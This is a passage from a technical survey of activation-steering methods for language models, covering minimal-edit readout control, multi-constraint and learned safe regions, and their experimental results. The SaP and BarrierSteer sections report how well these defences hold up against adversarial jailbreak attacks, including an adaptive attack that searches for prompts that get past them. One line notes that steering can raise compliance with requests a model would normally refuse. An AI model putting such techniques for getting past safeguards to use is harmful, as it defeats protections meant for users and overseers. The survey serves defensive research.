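Here wwᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of w. The matrix M has rank one, which means that whatever x is, Mx points along w. Adding Mx removes the activation's component along w, and adding m puts back the amount that brings the readout to c. For (1, 1) in the worked example, Mx = (−0.84, −1.12) and m = (0.6, 0.8), which add up to the earlier edit of (−0.24, −0.32). (The proposition in the TMLR version divides m by ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖². With that formula the readout would go from 7 to 25.)

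Cheng and Amo Alonso use this form to compare LiSeCo with activation transport (AcT), which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues introduced a few months after LiSeCo in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024). AcT replaces each entry a of the activation with ωa + β, with constants ω and β for that entry. To find these constants, Rodríguez and colleagues record the entry's values on two sets of sentences, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, sort both lists, and fit a line that maps each toxic value to the non-toxic value of the same rank. This map adjusts the spread of the values as well as their position. Steering vectors are the special case ω = 1, which only shifts the values. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the spreads of toxic and non-toxic activations differ, and they show on artificial data that a shift alone can then overshoot or undershoot.

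AcT's M is diagonal, so it can change every entry, but each change depends only on that entry's own value. LiSeCo's M combines all the entries into one readout and changes the activation only along w. AcT has no bounds, so it can't guarantee that any value will end up in a given range. When the aim is to suppress something, AcT edits only entries whose values fall within the range seen in the unwanted examples, because the fitted line is unreliable outside that range.

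Cheng and Amo Alonso claim two advantages for LiSeCo over AcT that are less clear than they suggest. They write that AcT needs aligned pairs of examples, but AcT forms its pairs by sorting, so no toxic sentence needs a non-toxic counterpart. They also write that the full version of AcT takes more computation. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that AcT's maps can be merged into the network's existing linear layers, where they add no computation at run time. LiSeCo can't be merged this way because it has to check a condition before editing.

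AcT also differs from LiSeCo in how it accounts for edits to earlier layers. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the first layer's map, run the network with that map in place, fit the second layer's map on the resulting activations, and so on through the later layers. They found this more effective than fitting all layers at once. LiSeCo fits its readouts on activations from the unedited network, although at run time earlier edits may have changed the activations reaching every edited layer after the first.

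LoReFT, from *ReFT* (2024), is a method for adapting a language model to a task by training edits to its activations instead of its weights. The edit is

θ = Rᵀ(Wx + b − Rx)

where R is a matrix with few rows, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, and training sets R, W and b. Rx lists the activation's coordinates along the rows of R, and Wx + b gives the values they should have. As Cheng and Amo Alonso prove, LoReFT's formula gives the smallest edit for which R(x + θ) = Wx + b. If R has the single row w/‖w‖, W is zero and b is a constant, it reduces to LiSeCo with a zero-width interval.

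The two methods still differ in how they get their directions and when they act. LiSeCo's w is trained to predict a label, and the designer picks the bounds. LoReFT trains its directions and targets on the text that the model should produce, so it doesn't need to assume that a direction that predicts a label well is also a good direction to edit along. It has no interval within which it leaves the activations unchanged, and it edits only chosen positions at the start and end of the prompt. A user can't tell from a trained LoReFT edit what quantity it controls, and has no limit to adjust.

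### The smallest edit by which measure?

So far, "smallest" has meant shortest in ordinary length. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that length is a poor measure of the damage an edit does, because a language model's features are not spread evenly over all directions. They instead measure the damage from an edit θ by the average of (h·θ)² over activations h recorded on ordinary text. By this measure, an edit does more damage if it runs in a direction in which those activations are large.

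The KKT steps carry over to a linear readout. If Σ is the matrix that turns an edit into its cost, θᵀΣθ, the cheapest edit to reach a bound c is

θ = (c − r)Σ⁻¹w/(w·Σ⁻¹w)

Suppose the squared change to the second entry is weighted four times as heavily as the squared change to the first. The minimal edit to the activation (1, 1) from the worked example is then (−0.46, −0.15) instead of (−0.24, −0.32). The new edit is longer, at 0.49 against 0.40, but its weighted sum of squares is 0.31 instead of 0.47, because most of the change is now in the first entry.

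Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, COAST, aims for an exact angle to a chosen direction while keeping the activation's length fixed. This problem has no closed-form solution, so COAST takes repeated small steps, which added 0.9% to 4% computational overhead in their experiments. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, their measure of damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. That alone doesn't show that the weighting matters, since stronger steering would presumably also increase the unweighted length of the edits. Better evidence is that COAST steered more successfully than the shortest rotation to the same angle while preserving the model's performance.

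*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* gives evidence that a longer edit can do less harm. It compares edits that turn an activation to the same angle but leave it with different lengths. If an activation starts perpendicular to the target direction, reaching a cosine of 0.7 takes an edit 0.76 times as long as the activation when the activation's length stays the same, and 0.85 times when it grows by 20%. The longer edit produced more fluent text, with perplexity lower by a factor of about 1.8, and had almost the same effect on the target behavior. The experiments applied strong edits to every token in seven models, so small corrections at the edge of an interval may behave differently.

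The best weighting is not obvious either. One could argue for nearly the reverse of COAST's, which would penalize moves less along directions where activations vary a lot, because such moves keep the activation within the range the network normally produces. If two classes of text have the same bell-shaped spread around different averages, the smallest edit under this weighting that shifts the ideal linear readout is along the difference between the averages. In Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment, edits along that direction changed behavior more than edits along the readout's own weights.

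## 2024 to 2026: holding toxicity, sentiment and language in range

The minimal edit puts a readout inside its interval by construction, but only experiments can show whether the generated text has the intended property. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on toxicity, negative sentiment, and the choice between English and Spanish. They used the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, which are not trained to follow instructions.

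### Prompts and scorers

The toxicity and sentiment readouts were each fitted to about 24,000 texts. The sentiment texts were film reviews, tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews in equal parts. The language readouts were fitted to only about 1,600 sentences from a collection of matched English and Spanish text, and in the middle layers they distinguished the two languages almost perfectly on held-out sentences.

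The test prompts were the first ten words of texts from the same datasets. For toxicity and sentiment, Cheng and Amo Alonso kept only harmless prompts and had the unedited model continue each one. Half of the final prompts had led to a toxic (or negative) continuation and half had not. This left 500 prompts per model for sentiment but only 160 to 186 for toxicity, because the models seldom produced toxic text. The language test used 100 English and 100 Spanish prompts.

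Each model generated up to 100 tokens per prompt. External classifiers scored the text, and text scoring above 0.5 counted as toxic, negative or English, depending on the classifier. The perplexity scores came from another language model, Qwen-2.5-3B.

The same classifiers labelled the readouts' training texts and scored the toxicity and sentiment of the generated text. The experiment therefore measures whether LiSeCo's output satisfies those classifiers, and human readers might judge it differently. The choice of prompts also makes every method look slightly better than it is, because a prompt entered the toxic half after one toxic continuation, and a second continuation without any edits would sometimes have been non-toxic. This effect is probably small, since the models sampled only from their few most likely tokens, and it shouldn't bias the comparison between methods.

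### From the readout to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on a series of target intervals 0.02 wide, from 0–0.02 up to 0.98–1. For every model and every property, the readouts at the edited layers landed in the requested interval. This confirms that the code implements the formula but little more, since they used the same readout to compute the edit and check the result.

Raising the interval increased the share of toxic, negative or English continuations on all three models. Users can therefore adjust these shares through the interval, but its values aren't calibrated, so a request for 0.3 doesn't produce a share of 30%. Only the English share covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The negative share covered less of it and the toxic share least, and even the most extreme intervals left some toxic and negative text.

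Language was the easiest property to control, even though its labels are strictly binary. The toxicity labels lie mostly near 0 or 1 and so provide few examples of mild toxicity, but this probably doesn't explain why toxicity was harder to control. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that a property can be easy to read with a linear readout without being fully controllable through it.

The target interval's effect on individual texts also depended on the attribute. Sentiment scores shifted gradually, so an intermediate interval could produce moderately negative text. Toxicity and language scores stayed clustered near 0 and 1, and an intermediate interval mainly changed how many continuations were toxic or English.

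### Comparison with prompting and other edits

Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo, at its best interval of 0 to 0.005, with activation addition, the linear form of activation transport (AcT), and prompting the instruction-tuned version of each model to avoid harmful and negative content (or to write in Spanish).

On prompts where the unedited model had produced unwanted text, LiSeCo did best on language, with almost every continuation in Spanish and the lowest perplexity. It reduced negativity about as much as AcT did, and it beat prompting and activation addition on both sentiment and naturalness. It was competitive on toxicity but had no clear lead.

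The win over activation addition is weak evidence, and the comparison with AcT is more informative. In the tests, every strength of 1 or more made the models repeat tokens, yet the best setting had a strength of 1. The word pair listed for sentiment also goes from "optimism" to "despair", which would make the text more negative unless the order is a mistake.

LiSeCo's advantage was clearer on the other half of the prompts, where the unedited model's text was already acceptable. LiSeCo barely changed the text's scores or perplexity. Prompting and activation addition made the text less natural, as did AcT to a lesser extent.

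These results are limited to harmless prompts. Cheng and Amo Alonso noticed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted property, and they recommend using it to prevent such text rather than to correct it. In the language test, Llama and Mistral usually switched to Spanish right after an English prompt, while Gemma first wrote several more tokens of English.

### Which layers to edit

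Cheng and Amo Alonso varied which layers they edited in the English-to-Spanish test. The table gives the outside classifier's average probability that the text is Spanish, with perplexity in brackets.

| Layers edited | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44 (10.6) | 0.46 (10.2) | 0.47 (16.2) |
| Middle only | 0.78 (9.0) | 0.46 (11.1) | 0.57 (8.6) |
| Last only | 0.40 (8.6) | 0.45 (10.6) | 0.42 (7.8) |
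| All before layer 8 | 0.80 (14.1) | 0.46 (10.7) | 0.76 (19.5) |
| Layer 8 and later | 0.99 (11.0) | 0.92 (10.6) | 0.99 (11.8) |
| All | 0.99 (21.5) | 0.96 (10.4) | 0.98 (41.8) |

The language prompts were a mix of English and Spanish, and a model normally continues in the language of its prompt. A value around 0.45 therefore probably means that the edits did almost nothing. If so, editing any single layer had almost no effect on Gemma, and editing only the last layer had almost none on any model, although it put that layer's readout in range as reliably as edits to other layers did theirs.

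On Llama and Mistral, editing any group of layers worked better than editing any single layer. On Gemma, editing the layers before layer 8 together had no more effect than editing one alone, and only groups that included the later layers worked. Editing all layers was as effective as starting at layer 8, but it roughly doubled perplexity on Llama and more than tripled it on Mistral. Gemma was the exception, producing slightly more Spanish with all layers edited without raising perplexity. Cheng and Amo Alonso suggest that the first layers are still building a representation of the input, so edits there do more damage. The results also show that small corrections can add up to a large disturbance.

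### Unfamiliar text

The language readouts are based on sentences from news, travel guides and textbooks. Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested the best settings on 100 English texts from each of three other sources. The table again gives the average probability that the continuation is Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in fitting | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
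| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral barely changed on poems and speeches. Their scores on code fell a little, perhaps partly because they wrote comments and messages in Spanish around English keywords. Gemma got much worse and often continued in French or Portuguese. A readout fitted only to separate English from Spanish is not trained to exclude Portuguese, and a Portuguese sentence looks more like the Spanish examples than the English ones.

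LiSeCo's guarantee covers only the readout, and it still held in these cases. On Gemma, the link between the readout and the language of the text did not carry over.

### Eight multilingual models

Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested LiSeCo on output language more thoroughly in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*. Amo Alonso is also an author of the LiSeCo paper, so this is not an independent replication.

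The models read a short story in one language and had to write its last sentence in another, with no instruction to switch. Michaelov and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it passed three tests:

- A classifier had to identify the target language.
- The answer had to be closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, as measured by a multilingual embedding model.
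- Its perplexity could be at most two standard deviations above the average for unedited text in that language.

They measured perplexity with simple word-sequence statistics because neural language models tend to give repetitive text misleadingly low perplexity. Cheng and Amo Alonso's perplexity figures come from a neural model, so they could have this problem.

Michaelov and colleagues expected the shortest edit to preserve the story's meaning. Multilingual models tend to place a sentence closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the other language, so a short move into the target region could plausibly end near the translation. However, the nearest point in the region may not be the translation, or correspond to any sentence at all.

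The main comparison method was difference-in-means steering, which adds the average activation for the target language minus the average for the source language. In a pilot on Llama 3.2 1B, this worked best at a single layer in the last third of the network, with the difference unscaled. LiSeCo worked best at all or most layers with a very strict bound. Michaelov and colleagues then ran both methods on eight other models that were larger or from different families, using 12 language pairs drawn from English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, with 1,512 test stories per pair.

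LiSeCo did better than difference-in-means on five models (BLOOM 7.1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Tiny Aya), about as well on Qwen 3 8B, and worse on EuroLLM 9B and Gemma 3 1B. On the first five, it did better even with one setting for all models, while difference-in-means had its layer chosen separately for each. This is a practical advantage, since choosing the layer and strength takes up much of the work in fixed steering.

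The single setting limits the readout's probability for the unwanted language to one in 100 million. This requires a weighted sum of −18.4 or lower, compared with −5.3 for Cheng and Amo Alonso's bound of 0.005. The edit is still the shortest one that meets the bound, but it may be long because the bound is so strict. Few activations probably meet the bound without an edit, so the rule may rarely have left an activation unchanged.

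LiSeCo's failures depended on the source and target languages. It could steer every model into English, but on EuroLLM it otherwise worked only from English to Spanish, and Gemma 3 showed a milder version of the same pattern. Michaelov and colleagues offer two explanations. The readout may separate two languages accurately along a direction that doesn't control which language the model outputs. And in a multilingual model, a two-way readout puts every other language on one side or the other, so "not English" may cover much more than Hindi. Gemma-2-2b's French and Portuguese continuations fit the second explanation.

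### How often the rule acts, and how strongly

The case for the minimal edit rests largely on its leaving compliant activations unchanged, and *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often that happens. RAPTOR is a method for fitting readouts by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The method sets the strength of the penalty by accuracy on held-out examples. For steering, it uses the rule from an earlier method, GCAV, which is the minimal edit with a single bound on the probability.

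The penalty matters for steering because hidden activations have thousands of entries and the labelled examples are often few. Gao and colleagues found that a linear rule could separate the training examples perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Without a penalty, the fit then keeps improving as the weights grow without limit. Multiplying w and b by the same factor doesn't move the boundary between the classes, but it does move the probability bounds. With w = (3, 4) and no constant, activations with a 1% probability lie 0.92 from the boundary, and doubling the weights reduces that distance to 0.46. Two readouts that classify equally well can therefore require quite different edits to meet the same 1% bound, which may help explain why the best bounds in the two LiSeCo papers are so far apart.

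The edit runs along w, so its direction changes if refitting the readout changes w. Gao and colleagues refitted the readouts 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time, and compared the resulting directions. The typical cosine between two directions was 0.90 with RAPTOR and 0.81 with a preset penalty.

They then steered toward and away from four properties: factual truth, hate speech, sarcasm and positive sentiment. The target probability was 0.9999 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other, at up to 26 layers. In three of the eight settings, they skipped layers whose readouts were unreliable. The readouts reached the target every time. The rule had to edit the activations in 54% to 83% of the layer–prompt pairs, depending on the setting.

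A pair can need no edit even when its text didn't already comply. When Gao and colleagues steered neutral prompts toward hate speech, 35% of the pairs needed no edit, which would mean that the readout already gave at least a 99.99% probability of hate. This share is probably so high because the readouts were overconfident, or because edits at earlier layers had already pushed the later readouts past the target.

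The edits also varied widely in length. Across settings, the median ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 and the 90th percentile from about 21 to 67. The longest edit was 249, and most of the very long ones were in layers 22 to 26. Even the shortest edit that meets a bound can therefore be long, so a controller meant to limit disturbance might do better with a cap on length, though it would sometimes miss the target.

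Successfully steering the readout changed the text modestly. Another language model judged three continuations of each of 100 neutral film-review prompts, without being told which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the strength of the requested sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with RAPTOR. A competing method of estimating the steering direction, with the same rule for setting steering strength, reached 2.14. Quality and naturalness were rated about 7.9 for both. These averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method's output was valid.

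Gao and colleagues also print one sample per setting. The sample steered toward hate speech praises diverse perspectives for making society more inclusive.

### Image generators

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, applied a related method, DSAS, to a model that generates images from text. A linear readout with a sigmoid estimates, for each token or region of the image, how strongly the unwanted or triggering property is present. The result h, between 0 and 1, sets how much of an existing steering method's edit to apply:

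new activation = (1 − h)x + hT(x)

Here T(x) is the activation after the full edit. In the paper's example, the edit makes the model draw pears. At a fixed strength, the model draws pears whatever the prompt asks for, while with DSAS it draws them only if the prompt is about fruit.

DSAS computes a readout h before it edits an activation, but the edit isn't minimal. At h = 0.6 it applies 60% of the full edit, even if a much smaller one would be enough, and it has no target interval for the readout. Because h comes from a sigmoid, which never reaches exactly zero, every activation gets at least a tiny edit. However, DSAS works with almost any steering method.

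Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS reduced toxicity in language models more than MERA did, with less loss of other abilities. MERA, which Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to the minimal edit because it scales each edit to the activation's distance from the readout's boundary, plus a margin. The comparison suggests that choosing the right activations and direction matters more for the output than landing exactly on a bound.

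Intermediate targets may be harder to reach in image models. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines attributes with ordered levels and measures how far the intermediate levels lie from the straight line between the two extremes. On a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means perpendicular to it, every intermediate level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7. A controller that moves an activation in a straight line from one extreme until the readout is halfway will probably end up some distance from the activations of real images at the middle level.

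## 2025 and 2026: several bounds at once and curved safe regions

A company that runs a chatbot may want it to be polite, avoid certain topics and write in Spanish at the same time. Cheng and Amo Alonso left joint constraints like these to future work. Buurmeijer and colleagues state the problem for any number of readouts but give a formula for only one. The smallest edit that satisfies several bounds can be far longer than the corrections for each bound alone, and the designer may have to learn the bounds from examples.

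### Several readouts at one layer

Let the columns of a matrix W be the weights of K readouts, and let the vectors b, L and U hold their constants and bounds. The smallest edit that satisfies every bound solves

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to L ≤ Wᵀ(x + θ) + b ≤ U

Finding the smallest edit that keeps every readout within its target interval is a quadratic program, like the one in a car's safety filter. Each target interval allows a slab of activations, and the safe region is where all the slabs overlap. This flat-sided region is called a polytope, and its sides are called facets.

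A bound is active if the edited readout lies exactly on it. Suppose the active bounds are known. Keep only their columns in W, and let d list the shift that each of these readouts needs. The KKT conditions from the one-readout case again require the edit to be a combination of the weights, θ = Wλ. Hitting the bounds requires WᵀWλ = d, so

θ = W(WᵀW)⁻¹d

With one column, this is the one-readout rule. The matrix to invert has only one row per active bound, so the calculation takes little compute even when activations have thousands of entries. If the weight vectors are perpendicular, the edit is the sum of the separate corrections.

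It is harder to find which bounds are active. Each interval can be active at its lower bound, at its upper bound or not at all, so ten intervals allow 59,049 combinations. A bound violated before the edit isn't always active at the smallest edit that satisfies all the bounds. Suppose two readouts have weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the first must rise by at least 1 and the second by at least 0.5. The edit (1, 0) satisfies both bounds by raising each readout by 1. Treating both bounds as active gives (1, −5), which is about five times as long because it forces the second readout back down to its bound. A quadratic-program solver rejects this answer because one of its multipliers has the wrong sign.

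### Conflicting and infeasible bounds

Now suppose the first of these readouts must rise by 1 and the second must fall by 1. Either correction alone has a length of about 1. Correcting the first adds (1, 0), which also raises the second, so the second must now fall by 2. The edit for that is (−1.98, −0.20), which leaves the first readout 1.98 below its bound, farther than the 1 it started with. Repeating the pair of corrections does converge, but each round closes only about 1% of the remaining distance, so halving that distance takes about 70 rounds.

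The solution is the edit (1, −20). The two readouts are nearly parallel, so separating them takes a large change to the second entry, which affects the second readout weakly and the first not at all. If both readouts had to rise by 1, the edit (1, 0) would be enough. Similar readouts therefore require a large edit only when their bounds push them in opposite directions.

Such an edit is also sensitive to small changes in the readout weights. If the second readout's weights were (1, 0.05), the edit would be (1, −40), and if they were (1, −0.1), it would be (1, 20). The two readouts here have a cosine of 0.995, so they are more similar in direction than two fits of the same readout typically were in the RAPTOR experiments (0.90).

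Bounds can also be infeasible, meaning that no edit satisfies them all, for example when two readouts have the same weights but one must be at least 5 and the other at most 3. If no readout's weights are a linear combination of the others', some edit always works. A handful of separately fitted readouts in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always meet this condition, so in practice conflicting bounds are more likely to require a huge edit than to have no solution.

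The usual remedy for both is to replace the hard limits with a penalty:

minimize ‖θ‖² + ρ × (sum of squared violations)

In the example, ρ = 10 gives the edit (0.05, −0.95), which moves each readout 0.05 in the required direction. With ρ = 1,000, the edit is (0.83, −16.7) and each readout moves 0.83. The penalty version always has a solution, but it no longer guarantees that any bound holds, and the designer has to choose ρ. The designer can also keep the most important bounds hard and soften the rest, as Ames and colleagues did for cars.

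Work on fixed steering vectors faces the same conflict. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) notes that vectors for different attributes can cancel each other at a token. Its method trains the vectors to be close to perpendicular and limits how many act at once. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) finds that simply adding the vectors works reliably for output language, conciseness and compliance with requests the model would normally refuse, when each vector is applied at the right layer and strength. Neither approach guarantees that a readout ends up within its target interval.

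### A safe region learned from examples

Nobody can write down the right bounds for harmfulness in advance, so Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learned them from examples labeled only "safe" or "unsafe". Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), passes the activation through a small trained layer, the concept encoder, which produces 16,384 features f. A penalty in training keeps most of these features near zero. Each facet k has weights φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and an activation counts as safe if φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every facet.

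The training loss adds up a safe example's violations over all facets, because a safe example has to lie inside every one. An unsafe example has to lie outside only one, so the loss assigns it to a single facet. Assigning every unsafe example to the facet it violates most could concentrate nearly all of them on a few facets, so Chen and colleagues move randomly chosen examples to other facets that those examples also violate. Many facets still stayed inactive, but some of the others specialized without category labels, including one that responded mainly to bullying.

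At each generated token, SaP looks for the smallest change to the layer 20 activation that puts it inside every facet. It measures size by the sum of the absolute changes to the entries, which favors changing few of them. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), minimizing this sum would change only the second entry.

In practice, Chen and colleagues use the penalty version and take 100 gradient steps. As printed, their loss also rewards moving deeper into the safe region. On Qwen2-1.5B that reward has a weight of 5,000, compared with 10 for violations, so the edits to that model were probably much larger than necessary.

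In tests with nine methods for producing adversarial prompts, which are meant to get harmful answers out of a model, SaP reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.1 points. Almost all of the remaining success on Qwen2 came from one adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model and succeeded every time.

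Chen and colleagues also report that SaP can produce incoherent text under attack, especially on Ministral. Such text is rarely harmful, so incoherence may account for some of the improvement there.

Two comparisons by Chen and colleagues show that recognizing unsafe activations is not enough. When they used the polytope only as a detector and replaced flagged tokens with "Sorry", attacks mostly failed, but Ministral's MMLU score dropped from 63.4% to 28.5%. A boundary that separates the examples well can also give a bad direction for steering. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural classifier and steered with it in the same way. On Llama2 it classified test examples better than the polytope (97.3% against 91.2%), but one attack still succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 0.4% with SaP. On Ministral, steering with this classifier raised one attack's success rate from 48.3% to 74.3%.

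The concept encoder made a large difference on Ministral but little on Qwen2. On Ministral, the average success rate was 51.5% with flat facets placed directly on the activations and 1.7% with the encoder. The encoder sets negative values to zero, so a facet that is flat in feature space is bent in activation space, where the safe region is generally not a polytope. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) later examined whether flat facets are the best choice, and its training converged to two planes. However, it used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses an activation as a few active features) and studied classification, not steering.

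### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn curved boundaries directly instead of using facets. Their method, BarrierSteer, uses barrier functions like those in safety filters. Each is a five-layer neural network b that takes an activation h and returns a number. By default there are four, which together have about as many parameters as SaP. The training loss has the same structure as SaP's. Every barrier should be positive on safe examples, and at least one should be negative on unsafe ones.

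The training data came from the models' responses to adversarial prompts for 320 harmful behaviors, and another 80 behaviors were used only for testing. A classifier judged each response as a whole, and every token in it received that label, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe. This gave about 2.75 million labeled activations per model.

BarrierSteer applies the safety filter's condition from one token to the next. It treats the difference between the current activation and the previous one, u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as the planned step. If any barrier is negative at hₜ, the controller looks for the step u closest to u₀ that satisfies

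∇bₖ(hₜ)·u ≥ −αbₖ(hₜ)

for every barrier k. Here ∇bₖ is the barrier's gradient, and α sets the steering strength. The edited activation is hₜ₋₁ + u. With one barrier, the edit is

θ = max(0, −αb − ∇b·u₀)∇b/‖∇b‖²

This differs from the minimal edit because the condition limits the change since the last token, not where the activation ends up. The table shows the results for a flat barrier, where the formula is exact.

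| Barrier at previous token | Barrier now | After minimal edit | After BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 | After BarrierSteer, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 2.03 | 5 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | −2.97 | 0 |
| −4 | −3 | 0 | −3 (no edit) | −1 |

An activation that has just left the safe region moves back well inside it, but one that has been outside for some time may hardly move. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one step doesn't guarantee a safe activation.

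### Merging the barriers

Tran and colleagues tried three ways of handling several barriers. The first gives all of them to a quadratic-program solver. The second keeps only the two most violated, for which there is an exact formula that covers the cases where one or both bounds are active. The third, their default, merges all K barriers into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h)))

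B is a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest barrier, so B ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is nonnegative. This makes B conservative, but less so as κ grows. Barriers with values 1 and 2 merge to 0.69 when κ = 1 and to almost exactly 1 when κ = 10.

On Qwen2, merging the barriers added 2.4 milliseconds to each steered token, compared with 33.8 for the solver and 190.7 for SaP. With 60 barriers instead of four, the solver took 275 milliseconds and merging took 9. A full set of test responses took 35.3 seconds without steering, 39.4 with merged barriers and 102.1 with SaP. SaP still needed 140 milliseconds per token with one gradient step instead of 100, so most of its delay doesn't come from the number of steps.

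To test merging, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. Without edits, Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, the two-barrier rule to 10.6%, the solver to 1.8% and the merged barrier to 0.9%. With linear readouts instead of neural networks, the rate was 2.9% for the merged barrier and 8.9% for the solver, so the curved boundaries helped.

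The 0.9% harmful rate depends on κ = 0.01. At that setting, fourteen barriers with the same value v merge to v − 264, so the merged barrier is far below zero unless the separate values are in the hundreds. Once any barrier turns negative, the rule makes a very large correction. With κ between 5 and 50, where B is close to the true minimum, the harmful rate was 7.6% to 9.0%, worse than the average for a single barrier. One likely reason is that a sharp minimum mostly corrects the worst barrier and lets the others fall, as in the two-readout example. Tran and colleagues report only the harmful rate for this test, so the effect on the model's other abilities is unclear. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut the MMLU score from 71.0% to 44.3%.

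### Results against adversarial prompts

For the four models in the main test, the table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that succeeded. The first figure is an average over nine attack methods that also supplied training data, and the second is for an adaptive attack that supplied none.

| Model | Nine attacks, unedited | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, unedited | SaP | BarrierSteer |
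|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

SaP does much worse on Ministral in Tran and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. They attribute such differences to their stricter split, which tests only on behaviors absent from training.

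They state that these results use α = 0.01, but their detailed results show that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 come from α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than without a defense, and 61% of the time on Ministral. The best α therefore differs between models. On Qwen2, α = 0.1 made the model refuse 60% of harmless prompts, up from 28% without steering.

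At the strengths in the table, refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4 percentage points, and MMLU scores fell by less than 2. Accuracy on grade-school math problems held up on three models but fell from 24.9% to 13.0% on Qwen2. Qwen2's accuracy fell to about the same level with SaP and two kinds of fixed steering, so the cause may be something these methods share.

In another experiment on Gemma, Tran and colleagues separated the decision to intervene from the edit itself. When they used their barriers only to trigger a fixed steering vector, the average success rate fell from 19.5% to 18.2%. With the same trigger, it fell to 12.5% when the edit removed a fixed direction from the activation, and to zero when the edit was computed from the barrier's gradient.

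### What a curved, learned boundary loses

With a flat boundary, the one-readout rule reaches the bound in one step, using the shortest possible edit. With a curved boundary, neither property is guaranteed, because the gradient describes the boundary only near the current activation. Suppose the safe region is a disk of radius 1, with b(x) = 1 − ‖x‖². At (2, 0) the barrier is −3 and its gradient is (−4, 0), so the flat approximation moves the activation by 0.75, to (1.25, 0), which is still outside the disk. A second step reaches (1.025, 0).

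If the safe region is instead everything outside the disk, with b(x) = ‖x‖² − 1, the same approximation overshoots. It moves (0.5, 0) to (1.25, 0), although the nearest boundary point is (1, 0). At the center of the disk the gradient is zero, so it gives no direction.

Taking several steps reduces these errors but is slower, since each step needs a new gradient. *WAQS* (2026) avoids this delay by using quadratic readouts. Their gradient is an affine function of the activation, so a designer can merge the whole edit into the network's weights in advance. *WAQS* proves that this is impossible for readouts of higher degree. However, a merged edit applies whether or not a bound is violated.

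*Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) applies barriers to generative planning. It keeps the one-step formula for a merged barrier m but replaces αb in the condition with κ·sgn(m)|m|^ρ. If ρ is below 1, this requires a stronger push near the boundary. In continuous time, the violation then reaches zero in finite time, while under BarrierSteer's condition it may shrink without ever reaching zero.

Tran and colleagues prove that violations of a merged barrier shrink exponentially, but only under a simplified model in which the activation moves exactly as the controller commands. In a language model, the controller can set the current activation, but the network computes the next token's starting activation from the whole text so far.

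Training also constrains the barrier only where there are labeled activations, and an edit can move an activation to where there are none. The barrier may be positive there even if the text is unsafe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim worst-case safety. An adaptive attack can search for places where the barrier is wrong, which may be why it still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma, where the nine other attacks no longer worked.

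## October 2025 to April 2026: feedback from layer to layer, and stability

Cheng and Amo Alonso's rule corrects each layer separately, but the next layer receives the edited activation and may undo or magnify the edit. Two later methods use feedback across layers. PID Steering (October 2025) builds each steering vector from the errors at the current and earlier layers. Activation-LQR (April 2026) uses a linear model of the layers to plan the edits in advance. Both aim for a setpoint rather than an interval, so they solve a slightly different problem from the minimal edit.

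### One error passed from layer to layer

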